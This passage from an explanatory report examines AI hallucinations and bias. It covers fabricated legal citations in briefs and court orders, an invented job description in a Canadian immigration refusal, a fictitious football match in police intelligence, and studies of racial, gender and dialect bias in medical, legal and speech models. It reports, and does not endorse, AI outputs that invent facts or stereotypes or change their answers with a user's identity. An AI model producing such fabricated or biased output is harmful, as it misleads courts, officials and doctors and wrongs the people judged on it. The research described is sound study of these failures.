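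The entries also differ a lot in seriousness, and some record only a warning. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 marked as leading to a professional sanction, and a median payment of $3,000 among the 158 that listed a meaningful sum. Besides invented cases, the database includes real authorities cited for something they do not support, which Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports in 933 of the 2,203 cases in the database on 19 October, about 42%.

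It is unclear whether the problem is growing. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. But cases often enter the database late. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, yet the database held only 117 cases dated October or later, so at least 33 of the additions were from before October. More late additions could reduce or erase the decline.

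Sobel, Liu and Park tried to measure the rate of invalid citations directly in millions of American filings from 2015 to 2025. They found that about 6% of citations were invalid every year, with no spike after chatbots arrived. This is evidence against a large rise in invalid citations, but it cannot rule out thousands of AI fabrications, because a few thousand would barely add to the errors lawyers were already making. The researchers also found it very hard to tell a hallucinated citation from a human mistake.

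### Error rates of legal research tools

Specialised legal research products usually use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they first search a library of real cases and statutes, then give the results to a language model to write the answer. This should make invented cases rarer, but the search can still return the wrong case, or the model can misread the right one.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination‐Free?*, tested tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, had advertised as avoiding hallucinations. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal library. These figures are getting old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the paper was last updated as a preprint in May 2024 and doesn't cover the newer products, Westlaw's CoCounsel and Lexis's Protégé.

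Vals AI's *VLAIR* put 200 American legal research questions to three specialised products and ChatGPT in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. The specialised products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, which could search the web. They scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for citing suitable sources. The accuracy figure excludes questions that the products failed to answer, and an answer could be wrong without containing an invented case.

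The test also provides little evidence about the products most lawyers use because, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out, the market leaders are missing. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and some that had signed up for an earlier round chose not to take part in this one. If weak products are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will be too favourable.

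The newest test of retrieval, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), covers systems the researchers built themselves by combining two search methods with four language models. They asked the systems about European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code, then checked each claim in every answer separately. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim.

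The lowest figure, 8.3%, needs some caution. It is the share of civil code answers from GPT-5 with a keyword search that had an unsupported or contradicted claim, but the paper also reports that 16.6% of the same system's answers had a contradicted claim. The 8.3% should include all of those answers, so at least one of the two figures must come from a different count from the one the paper describes.

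Das and colleagues also found that questions containing a false assumption were especially likely to produce hallucinations. Questions phrased as a legal expert would ask them generally produced fewer hallucinations than questions phrased as a citizen or civil officer would ask them. People without a lawyer may therefore get worse answers from the same tool, and they are also the least able to check those answers.

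| Test | Systems | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Lexis and Westlaw tools, older versions | Answers with a hallucination | 17% to 33% |
| Vals AI | Three legal products and ChatGPT, July 2025 | Accuracy score, questions answered | 78% to 81% |
| Das and colleagues | Eight research systems, 2026 | Answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | 8% to 48% |
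| Demir | Six language models, October 2026 | Wrong choices when no right choice was offered | 38% to 86% |

Demir tested how often AI models pick a wrong holding (the point of law a case decided) when the right one is missing. Each question showed a passage in which a court cites a case, with the holding removed. The model had to pick the holding from a list or answer that none fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the right holding in the list with one from another case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked a holding in 38% of these, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%, and the older GPT-4o-mini in 86%. These are small, cheap models, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones might do better.

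In one example, all six language models chose the same wrong holding, so asking several of them and trusting their agreement would not have caught the error. Demir had more success pairing a language model with a "decision model", which writes no text and only gives a probability for each option. When the system accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of questions. But the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. This is worthwhile if a wrong citation does much more harm than an extra lookup, as it usually would in a court filing.

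Automatic checkers have a similar problem with false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them using legal databases. It found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were counted as false. Some of those alarms might have identified real mistakes by the original lawyers, since the checker found several such mistakes in briefs written before language models came into use.

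Errors from specialised tools reach courts. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). The newer products therefore also produce errors, although one case doesn't show how often. These errors may be harder to spot. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, which can happen in a brief that cites only real cases.

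### Invented law in decisions

Hannah Payne is serving life in prison plus 13 years in Georgia for murdering and falsely imprisoning Kenneth Herring and for a firearms offence. She asked the trial court for a new trial. The Supreme Court of Georgia's opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (Land, 2026) describes what followed.

Deborah Leslie, the assistant district attorney on the case, used AI software to draft the state's brief against the motion and did not check the cases it cited. Some did not exist, and others did not support the points she cited them for. She also used the software to draft a proposed order for the judge to sign. Lawyers commonly write the text of the ruling they want. On 12 September 2025 the trial court refused Payne a new trial in an order that was largely Leslie's work and included nine citations that were fictitious or did not support the point.

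Payne appealed, and in December Leslie filed another brief with false citations. At the hearing on 18 March 2026, the justices asked her whether the citations had been in the draft she gave the trial court. She said she did not believe so and that the order had been revised. Two days later the court ordered a written explanation. On 27 March she admitted using AI for the briefs and the proposed order without verifying the citations. She identified twelve more bad citations in her trial court briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief.

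Even this list was incomplete. The justices found that one of the cases she had said merely failed to support her point appeared not to exist, and that she had missed at least one other misused case. Both cases were also in the trial court's order.

On 5 May the Supreme Court vacated the order and sent the case back for a new one, which neither side's lawyers may draft. It suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and admonished her and her office, though two justices dissented from the admonishment of the office. It also ordered the state to hand over its communications with the trial court about the proposed order.

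The fabrication deprived Payne of a ruling based on actual law, and she lost almost eight months to one that no court should have issued. She is again entitled to a proper decision on her motion, but her conviction and sentence stand and her appeal is still undecided. Nobody can say yet whether the false citations changed the outcome, because the Supreme Court did not decide whether she deserved a new trial, and the trial court could refuse one again using real cases.

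The adversarial check failed here because the judge adopted the state's proposed order, which made the false cases in it part of the judge's own reasons. If those cases had appeared only in the state's brief, they would have been an argument for the judge to test.

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders containing errors from their staff's use of AI. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers then told him that his opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Neals withdrew the opinion and later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission. The company lost a few weeks, and its motion to dismiss was again undecided. The withdrawal does not show whether Neals would have ruled differently with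 correct citations, because a ruling can be sound even when the citations supporting it are wrong.

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued an order temporarily blocking a state law that restricted diversity programmes in public education. The state's lawyers pointed out that the order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that the law did not contain, and the court replaced it on 23 July. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the administrative office of the federal courts that a law clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that his chambers had posted an early draft before the usual review.

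The state was bound for three days by an order with false contents, but the errors probably made no difference to the result, because the replacement also blocked the law. Wingate wrote that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning. He was judging his own order, but the quick replacement with the same result supports his assessment.

Wingate removed the first order from public view so that nobody would cite it, although a copy survives as an exhibit to a later motion. Publishers of case law face a similar problem when a real decision names a fake case. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) examines how legal databases represent these fake cases. If a fake case appeared like any other citation, a later reader could think it was real because a court had mentioned it.

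Private tribunals can make the same mistake. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because of invented authorities. Annulment removes a defective decision, but the winning side loses its award and the dispute may have to start again. The parties normally pay the arbitrator, so they may pay twice. Annulment on this ground also does not decide who should have won.

### Invented facts in decisions

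Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was working at McMaster University in Canada when she applied for permanent residence. The immigration department refused her application in February 2026, saying that her duties did not match the work experience she claimed. Powell (2026) reports in *Immigration Corner*, a lawyer's column that draws on the *Toronto Star*, that the refusal letter described her as wiring control circuits, building robot panels and programming. She had never done this work or said that she had.

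In the letter, the department disclosed that it had used generative AI in reviewing the application and said that an officer had verified the generated content. This was apparently the first refusal in which the department acknowledged using generative AI. The disclosure makes an AI fabrication likely but doesn't prove one. An officer could have pasted in text from another applicant's file, or an AI system could have summarised the wrong document. The department says that its AI tools neither refuse applications nor recommend refusal. This could be true even here, since an officer who makes every decision personally can still rely on a false summary.

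Adé's lawyer asked for reconsideration and the department reopened the file. The refusal had deprived her of a decision based on her own work, and she had to find, and perhaps pay for, legal help to get one. Reopening the file did not grant her residence, so the refusal's effect on her was only partly undone at that point. The link between error and outcome is much clearer than in Payne's case, because the department gave the mismatch in duties as its reason and the duties were not hers. Without them, it would have needed a different reason to refuse her.

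The fabrication was also unusually easy to spot, since any biomedical researcher would notice robot panels in a description of her job. If the letter had instead described a different kind of laboratory work, she might have thought the refusal was a disagreement about how to classify her job and never suspected that the description was false.

In Britain, West Midlands Police recommended to a local safety group that visiting fans get no tickets for Aston Villa's football match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2025. The police intelligence included a match that had never taken place, invented by an AI tool. Jacques (2026), in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, reports the preliminary findings of Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, who reviewed the episode for the government.

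Cooke's findings suggest but do not establish that the fictitious match did not decide the ban. He found that the decision rested on spoken briefings to the safety group on 7 and 16 October, which he was satisfied were "not materially inaccurate", apart from one discrepancy. The false statements he identified were in a letter of 10 October and a report of 24 October, and the report came too late to influence either briefing. They included exaggerations about the behaviour of Maccabi fans in Amsterdam a year earlier, which were unrelated to the fictitious match.

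But Cooke also found that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, had shaped the recommendation. By his account, the police were already inclined towards a ban, so they were less likely to check false information that supported one. He thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided on their advice. The invented match may therefore have made the police more confident in the ban, even if the ban would have happened without it.

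The fans lost the chance to attend, and nobody could restore it once the teams had played. The police apologised for the effect on individuals and communities. A correction after the match helped the fans much less than an earlier one would have. Payne and Adé, by contrast, could at least get a new decision.

An AI system can also do damage by misrepresenting a real fact. In 2024 the information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria reported on a child protection worker who had used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The parents faced charges over sexual offences. According to the case file, the father had used the child's doll for a sexual purpose. The worker's report instead presented the doll as a sign that the parents were giving the child age-appropriate toys.

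The report misrepresented what the doll showed, presenting evidence of danger as evidence of good care. Checking whether each object in the report appeared in the file would not have caught the error, because the doll was real. The commissioner found that the error had not changed the decisions of the child protection service or the court. But the child lost some privacy because the worker had entered sensitive details about the case into ChatGPT, and no later correction could undo that.

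If the court had believed the report and had little other evidence, it might have left the child at greater risk. A young child could not have read the report and objected, and the parents had no reason to correct an error in their favour. The error in Adé's case was corrected because the person it hurt also knew the facts. In child protection these can be different people, so catching an error depends much more on somebody comparing the report with the file.

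### When a client pays for the lawyer's error

Most sanctions for false citations fall on the lawyer, but some end the client's case. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York, Katherine Polk Failla, entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue, a company whose lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations, some of them in documents meant to account for earlier ones. The company therefore lost without a ruling on the strength of its defence, which might have failed anyway. Unless a court reopens the judgment, the company's remaining option is a claim against the lawyer.

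A federal judge in Massachusetts imposed a sanction aimed more at the lawyer. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a California lawyer used fictitious cases and holdings in three filings in an insurance dispute. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. His clients could continue, but they needed a new lawyer, who would have to learn the case from the beginning.

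People who represent themselves have no lawyer to take the penalty for citing invented cases. In 2023 a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a man who had relied on such cases and ordered him to pay the other side's legal fees. The same year, a court in Western Australia dismissed the appeal of a man named Nash, who had cited invented authorities, possibly with ChatGPT's help. They probably didn't change the outcome, because the judges found that nothing else in his argument could have succeeded.

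A client may never learn about the kind of error that Harvey's test found, such as an unnecessary concession or a missing argument. Such an error would not lead to a sanction or appear in Charlotin's database, and the client would see only that the case was lost.

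## How fabricated and biased output reinforces stereotypes

A stereotype is a generalisation about a social group that somebody applies to a person without evidence about that person. Most of the false entries described so far look like accidents. The mushrooms in Rebecca Green's letter and the robot panels in Kémy Adé's had no obvious connection to any group either person belonged to. But some errors are linked to a person's social group, and these could reinforce stereotypes in three ways. An AI system can invent something that is itself a stereotype. It can make more errors about members of one group, whatever those errors are. Or it can answer the same question differently for different people because it has detected signs of who they are.

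Researchers have documented all three, mostly in tests. Whether the errors strengthen a stereotype is a separate question, because that requires people or other AI systems to repeat them, believe them and act on them.

### Inventions that are stereotypes

An early example comes from speech recognition. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed each recording in April 2023 and again in May, then looked for passages that differed between the two transcripts. When one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added text about a bowl of softened butter in April and an egg wash in May. It hallucinated on about 1.4% of the recordings, but the true rate was probably higher because the search missed any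 fabricated text that was the same in both transcripts.

About 38% of the hallucinated transcripts contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up relative, a false health problem or a demographic stereotype. They grouped stereotypes with violence and sexual innuendo, and this group appeared in 19% of the hallucinated transcripts, so stereotypes alone were rarer. In one example, a speaker recalled being scared of traffic, and Whisper added a remark about men who are homeless or ill. In another, it added "extremely barbaric" to a description of a family waving from a truck. Both additions attribute a prejudice to the speaker rather than stereotyping the speaker, and there is no sign that Whisper produced them because of who was talking.

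Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, looked for fabricated details that depend on the patient's race. They took 200 published patient cases, removed any mention of race, and made four versions of each, with a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian patient. GPT-3.5 then wrote medical reports from each version, and three members of the team compared them. In 16 of the 200 cases, GPT-3.5 had changed the patient's details in a biased way, such as by writing that Black men had taken a safari trip in South Africa. In 21 cases, the diagnoses differed substantially. For identical symptoms, it could diagnose HIV in Black patients, tuberculosis in Asian patients and a cyst in white patients.

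The safari is both a fabrication and a stereotype, and in a real record it might lead a doctor to test for malaria. However, the model was likely to invent details because the prompt required nine sections, including a case history and the outcome of treatment, but gave only a short description of the patient's condition. An AI scribe summarises a whole conversation, so it has less to make up, although scribes also fill gaps when a recording is unclear. The researchers had also set GPT-3.5 to vary its answers, so some of the differences between the four versions may be due to chance. Its successor, GPT-4, gave more balanced cost estimates but still tended to predict longer hospital stays for white patients.

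Language models that generate fictional patients can also misrepresent how diseases are distributed between men and women. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* compared the share of men and women in AI-generated patient records with the real figures for 20 diseases. Four of the seven models got the proportions significantly wrong for 18 of the diseases. The two exceptions were pre-eclampsia and prostate cancer, which each occur in only one sex. A statistically significant difference can still be small, but if a hospital trained software on such records, the software would learn the wrong proportions.

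A stereotype can also appear as a general medical claim. *Same child, different risk*, a study of model output on the causes of childhood obesity, cites research by Omiye and colleagues in which four commercial models repeated discredited ideas about racial differences. Such a claim can do more damage than a false detail in one patient's file, because a model can repeat it to any doctor who asks about that group.

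### Unequal error rates

Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the recordings of people without it. The gap was slightly wider, 1.8% to 1.1%, when Koenecke and colleagues matched the two groups for age, gender, race, education and other characteristics. They suspected that pauses were a cause. Recordings of people with aphasia contained no detectable speech for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the others. During a pause Whisper receives only background noise, and it may fill the gap with plausible text.

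The researchers' regression suggests that pauses explain only part of the gap. Its coefficients imply that the longer pauses of speakers with aphasia raise the odds of a hallucination by about 28%. Having aphasia raises the odds by roughly another 44% for reasons the regression does not identify, though this estimate is uncertain. Speakers with aphasia also said fewer words per recording, which lowers the odds by about 20%. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but with only 27 African American speakers, they could easily have missed one.

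OpenAI had fixed most of these errors by December 2023. Koenecke and colleagues then retested the 187 recordings that had produced hallucinations, and 12 still did, nine of them from people with aphasia. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable hallucinations on the same recordings, which shows that a speech-recognition system could handle the pauses. The researchers had picked these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the other systems might still hallucinate on others.

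In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026) tested an AI scribe on simulated consultations, changing the speaker's accent but keeping the words the same. Neither the patient's accent (p = 0.85) nor the doctor's (p = 0.98) significantly affected the number of errors, and most errors were omissions. The patient's personality, as played by actors, made no significant difference either. But the accent test covered one product and 70 consultations, mostly with clear synthetic voices, so it could have missed a small effect.

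Speech impairments affected the scribe's accuracy more. It recognised nearly every word from speakers with a cleft palate or a vowel disorder, but did much worse with phonological impairment, a difficulty with the sound patterns of speech. Because the recordings were not medical conversations, the researchers scored transcripts word by word instead of checking finished notes. The results show that the scribe made far more transcription errors with some speakers than with others, but not what it would have written in their medical records.

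Accents may also affect the transcript more than the note. In *Accents Still Confuse AI*, Fatapour and colleagues found that Whisper and a variant of it made significantly more errors with non-native speakers of English. Correcting the transcripts with GPT-4o, a language model, restored the lost accuracy. The language model inside a scribe may make similar corrections as it writes the note, which would reconcile this result with Draper and colleagues' finding. But these corrections are guesses from context, so they probably work best when a patient says something typical.

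Patients who speak through an interpreter face an additional source of error. In Rabotin's *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), medical students acted out five consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes, ten in the patient's words and ten in the clinician's. Two AI scribes then wrote notes from the recordings, which included both languages. One scribe repeated 11 of the mistakes, 8 in the patient's words and 3 in the clinician's. The other repeated 12, 10 in the patient's words and 2 in the clinician's. When the Spanish speaker described an itchy throat and the interpreter called it burning, both scribes recorded a burning throat. In another consultation, the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well, and one scribe wrote that the patient had "no other hearing problems".

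A human note-taker who understood only English would have copied many of these mistakes too, so the test doesn't show that scribes are worse than people. But the scribes had access to the Spanish words, and one of them recovered a symptom, wheezing, that the interpreter had left out. Any errors of this kind affect only patients who speak another language and need an interpreter.

Doctors interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* mentioned errors they linked to accents, and drafts that mixed up the speakers when relatives, staff or interpreters were in the room. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In *Listening to Users when Auditing Medical AI Scribes*, Koenecke, Nunez and colleagues (2026) argue that the risks fall disproportionately on patients with speech disorders or psychiatric illness. They want auditors to test scribes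 on recordings that represent real patients.

A higher error rate could indirectly reinforce a stereotype, even though it does not by itself express one. If the software garbles what people with aphasia say, and notes about them contain more odd remarks and contradictions as a result, a reader may conclude that the patients are confused. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested how readers judge the patients.

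### Different answers to the same question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether models change their advice according to how a person writes. They took 8,011 real chatbot conversations with 1,396 people whose age, gender and ethnicity were recorded, and added the same questions to the end of each. The medical questions asked whether to seek care for a symptom, and a doctor had checked that the right answer did not depend on who was asking. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 answered yes or no, and the researchers measured the probability of each answer.

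Llama 3 gave Black and white users significantly different answers on a little under half of the medical questions. This figure would probably be lower for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, and a slight influence can change the answer when a model is that uncertain.

Both models told Black users to seek medical attention more often than they told white users. This might mean unnecessary trips to the doctor for Black users, or too little encouragement for white users to go. The test can't show which, because it measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. Older users, by contrast, were less likely to get advice to see a doctor for the same symptoms, which is more worrying if the symptom is serious.

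The legal results were just as mixed. The researchers asked about users' rights, such as whether an employee can refuse to let an employer track their phone, and counted how often the answer favoured the user. Qwen 3 gave favourable answers more often to Black users than to white users, and Llama 3 gave them more often to women than to men. A favourable answer can still do harm if it is wrong, because the user may rely on a right that doesn't exist. With both models, women were less likely than men to get the answer that they qualified for American government benefits, although gender was irrelevant to eligibility.

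Where users live may explain part of the legal differences. Most of the Black people in the dataset came from Africa, and employment law varies between countries, so a model that inferred a user's location might have answered differently for a relevant reason. The average shifts charted for ethnicity and gender were also small, at about 0.1 or less in log odds. A shift of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5%. Individual answers can shift by more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

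Other researchers state the patient's background outright. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as the symptoms justified, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025).

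A later study with some of the same authors found differences in the opposite direction. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave 12 models 100 invented cases of dizziness, each in one unlabelled version and 33 versions with different patient labels. The models referred Black transgender women for mental health care 12.2 percentage points less often than the unlabelled patient, and homeless patients 7.7 points less often. They recommended brain imaging 4 points more often for low-income patients. The earlier study used different symptoms and different models, and either difference could explain the reversal.

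The gaps in Tessler's test shrank when the case description contained clearer diagnostic information, which fits with Kearney's choice of uncertain questions. A model seems to rely on a patient's identity mainly when the medical facts leave the answer open, so vague notes may produce the most biased advice.

In both studies, the researchers had written the label into the cases. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) came closer to everyday use by taking the care records of 617 older people in London and making a male and a female version of each. Summaries by Google's Gemma focused more on physical and mental health problems when the person was a man, and more often played down women's needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any measure. A council choosing between these two 2024 models could have avoided the measured bias by testing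 them first.

Results also varied by model in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested that women had less need for pain medication. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the wider literature, in which 15 of 16 studies that looked for gender bias found some. That probably overstates how common serious bias is, since researchers are more likely to publish results that show a difference.

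### Dialect and criminal sentences

In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts with the same meaning in standard American English and in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The models linked speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. When the texts were tweets by a criminal defendant, the models also chose harsher sentences for those speakers.

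*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points out that the same models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named the race. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. That training seems to have taught the models to avoid negative statements about a named group without removing the negative associations with its dialect. An audit that changes only the word for a person's race would therefore miss this bias.

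Newer models still show racial bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models tested rated writers of African American English as less professional and less educated than writers of standard English. All 19 also rated them less employable, although that gap was statistically significant in only 14. The models came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, so the cause is unlikely to be one company's training method.

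*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of Hofmann's work on three models, using 15 pairs of sentences. Asked to choose between software engineer and janitor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose janitor for 14 of the 15 writers of African American English and 8 of the 15 writers of standard English. It called 10 of the first group lazy and 3 of the second. However, the pairs were not perfectly matched. In one, "I am exhausted after working all day" became "I be tired as hell after workin all day", which adds a mild swear word as well as changing the dialect.

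Neither newer study repeated the sentencing experiment. Ullasci and colleagues came closest by asking models whether the writer was likely to get into trouble, and the models answered "unlikely" for nearly every text in either dialect. Kearney and colleagues also cite a study in which dialect had no significant effect on the universities and places to live that a model recommended. So the evidence that current models form worse impressions of these writers is strong, but the evidence that the models would sentence them more harshly is older and less certain.

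### When the evaluator decides the result

Some studies use one language model to judge the answers of another, and the choice of judge can change the conclusion. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, generated questions from simulated mental health patients and had three models classify the answers, for example by whether they advised the patient to seek medical help. Agreement between the judges averaged 0.118 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A common standard for human judges is at least 0.6.

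OLMo and Qwen judged the same set of answers. In OLMo's judgments, questions with few details drew more advice to seek help than detailed ones. Qwen's judgments showed the opposite, and both results were statistically significant. Neither the patient's race nor gender significantly affected the treatment advice. The models in this test were small, and stronger ones might agree more often.

This problem affects the overall bias scores of Ullasci and colleagues, which came from an AI judge. It matters less for their counts of jobs and adjectives, or for the studies by Kearney and Tessler, where the models answered fixed questions and nobody had to interpret the wording. A simulated patient can still differ from a real one, but changing the evaluator cannot remove those differences.

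### Hiding identity cues

If a person's identity changes a model's answer, one remedy is to withhold that information, which is more effective than telling the model to disregard it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models 65 scenarios that required a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and compared each answer with the one the model gave when the scenario mentioned neither.

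The table shows the average distance between the two answers in logits, or logarithms of odds. A distance of 1.34 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to 79% or 21%. A distance of 3.85 would move it to 98% or 2%.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
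| Consider only a redacted version, with the original still in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the ones the models gave without the information. The first three reduced the average differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people over others. The last instruction removed the significant group differences, but individual decisions were still far from those made without the information. So a bias score averaged over many people can improve while the decisions about particular people get less reliable.

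Actually removing a detail works better, because it can't affect a model's answer if the model never receives it. Christian and Mazor let models send a redacted question to a fresh copy of themselves. When the researchers supplied an answer based on a correctly redacted question, the models mostly adopted it, and the significant differences between groups disappeared. But on their own, the models used the option in at most 35% of cases, and GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in up to a third of its redacted questions.

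Dialect is harder to remove than a label. Ullasci and colleagues found that an instruction to judge content and not dialect cut Claude Haiku's gap in bias scores by two-thirds but widened the gap for Llama 3.2. They got the smallest gap for all three models by having one copy of the model write an answer, a second criticise it and a third revise it. Rewriting a patient's words in standard English would also hide the dialect, but it might change what the patient meant.

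In medicine, hiding a patient's sex or age can replace a biased answer with a wrong one, because both affect which diseases are likely. Redaction also doesn't fix unequal error rates, since Whisper failed on recordings with long pauses without being given any label for the speaker. Where identity has to stay in the file, Tessler's results suggest that giving the model fuller clinical information could make its answer depend less on the label.

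### From a biased output to a stronger stereotype

The studies above show that AI output can contain stereotypes, which is a weaker claim than that it reinforces them. Suppose a scribe invents heavy drinking in its note about a homeless patient. For the stereotype to come out stronger, four more things have to happen:

- Another person or AI system copies the entry into later documents.
- A reader believes it.
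- The reader acts on it, perhaps by blaming the patient's pain on alcohol.
- People or AI models learn from the resulting records that homeless patients drink, and become more likely to write or believe the next such entry.

The first three are enough to harm this patient. Only the fourth carries the stereotype on to other people.

Researchers have measured copying more directly than the other steps. The two scribes Rabotin tested passed on more than half of the planted mistakes, but they were turning speech into a note, not copying from one note to another. Mount Sinai's earlier test found that language models also sometimes repeat false claims that appear in hospital notes. Neither study compared stereotyped entries with other errors, so it is unclear whether an invented drinking habit spreads more easily than a wrong dose.

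Whether reviewers believe false entries is harder to observe, because the doctors who described correcting their drafts could report only the errors they had caught. Confirmation bias may make reviewers more likely to miss stereotyped entries, and it may also have contributed to the West Midlands police accepting the invented football match. But that is one case, and it did not involve a stereotype. An experiment could test for this effect by planting equally false entries in simulated notes, some of them stereotypical, and counting how many of each kind reviewers catch.

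Most of the studies measure advice or ratings, not the actions that follow. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) cautions that its measurements of dialect bias do not translate directly into decisions, and leaves the effect on decisions to future research. Rickman's study comes closest, since a social worker could use one of its summaries to decide how much care an older woman gets, but it measured the wording of the summaries, not the care. Adé's case shows that an official can act on an invented fact, though the job invented for her had nothing to do with a stereotype.

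People and models could both learn stereotypes from AI output. Medical students might absorb a skewed picture of patients from AI-written teaching cases. The study of Chinese models found that Baichuan was more likely than the other two to underrepresent ethnic minorities in such cases, but it did not examine what students learned from them. A stereotype that becomes more common in a model's training text should also become more likely in its output. But patient records are mostly confidential, which limits how many false entries reach a general-purpose model.

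Some bias also arises without false records, so correcting a hospital's files would not remove it. *Dialect vs Demographics* traces part of the bias against African American English to filters that remove the dialect from training data, so that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. The models then have little chance to learn it as ordinary speech.

To strengthen a stereotype through learning, false entries would also have to be biased in the same direction. All 19 models gave African American English low ratings, so the effects of those ratings could add up. Mental health recommendations for marginalised patients were too frequent in one study but fell below the neutral baseline in another, so records written with a mixture of models might blur that stereotype rather than strengthen it.

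## How serious a wrong output is: expected harm, comparison with people, and injustice

The harm AI errors do depends on what the errors are as well as how often they occur. An AI scribe that misspells a street name in one in ten notes is less dangerous than one that invents a drug allergy in one in a thousand. The seriousness of an error also depends on who would have done the work otherwise, and on whether the person affected had a right to something better.

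### Expected harm

The expected harm of an output is the damage it does on average:

expected harm = chance of an error × chance that nobody catches it × severity

If an AI scribe drafts 10,000 notes and 5.3% contain a significant error, the rate measured in drafts that doctors rated at Davis, then 530 notes have one. If reviewers catch 80% of these errors, 106 notes go into patients' records uncorrected. The 80% is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. If reviewers caught 50%, 265 bad notes would remain, and if they caught 95%, about 27 would.

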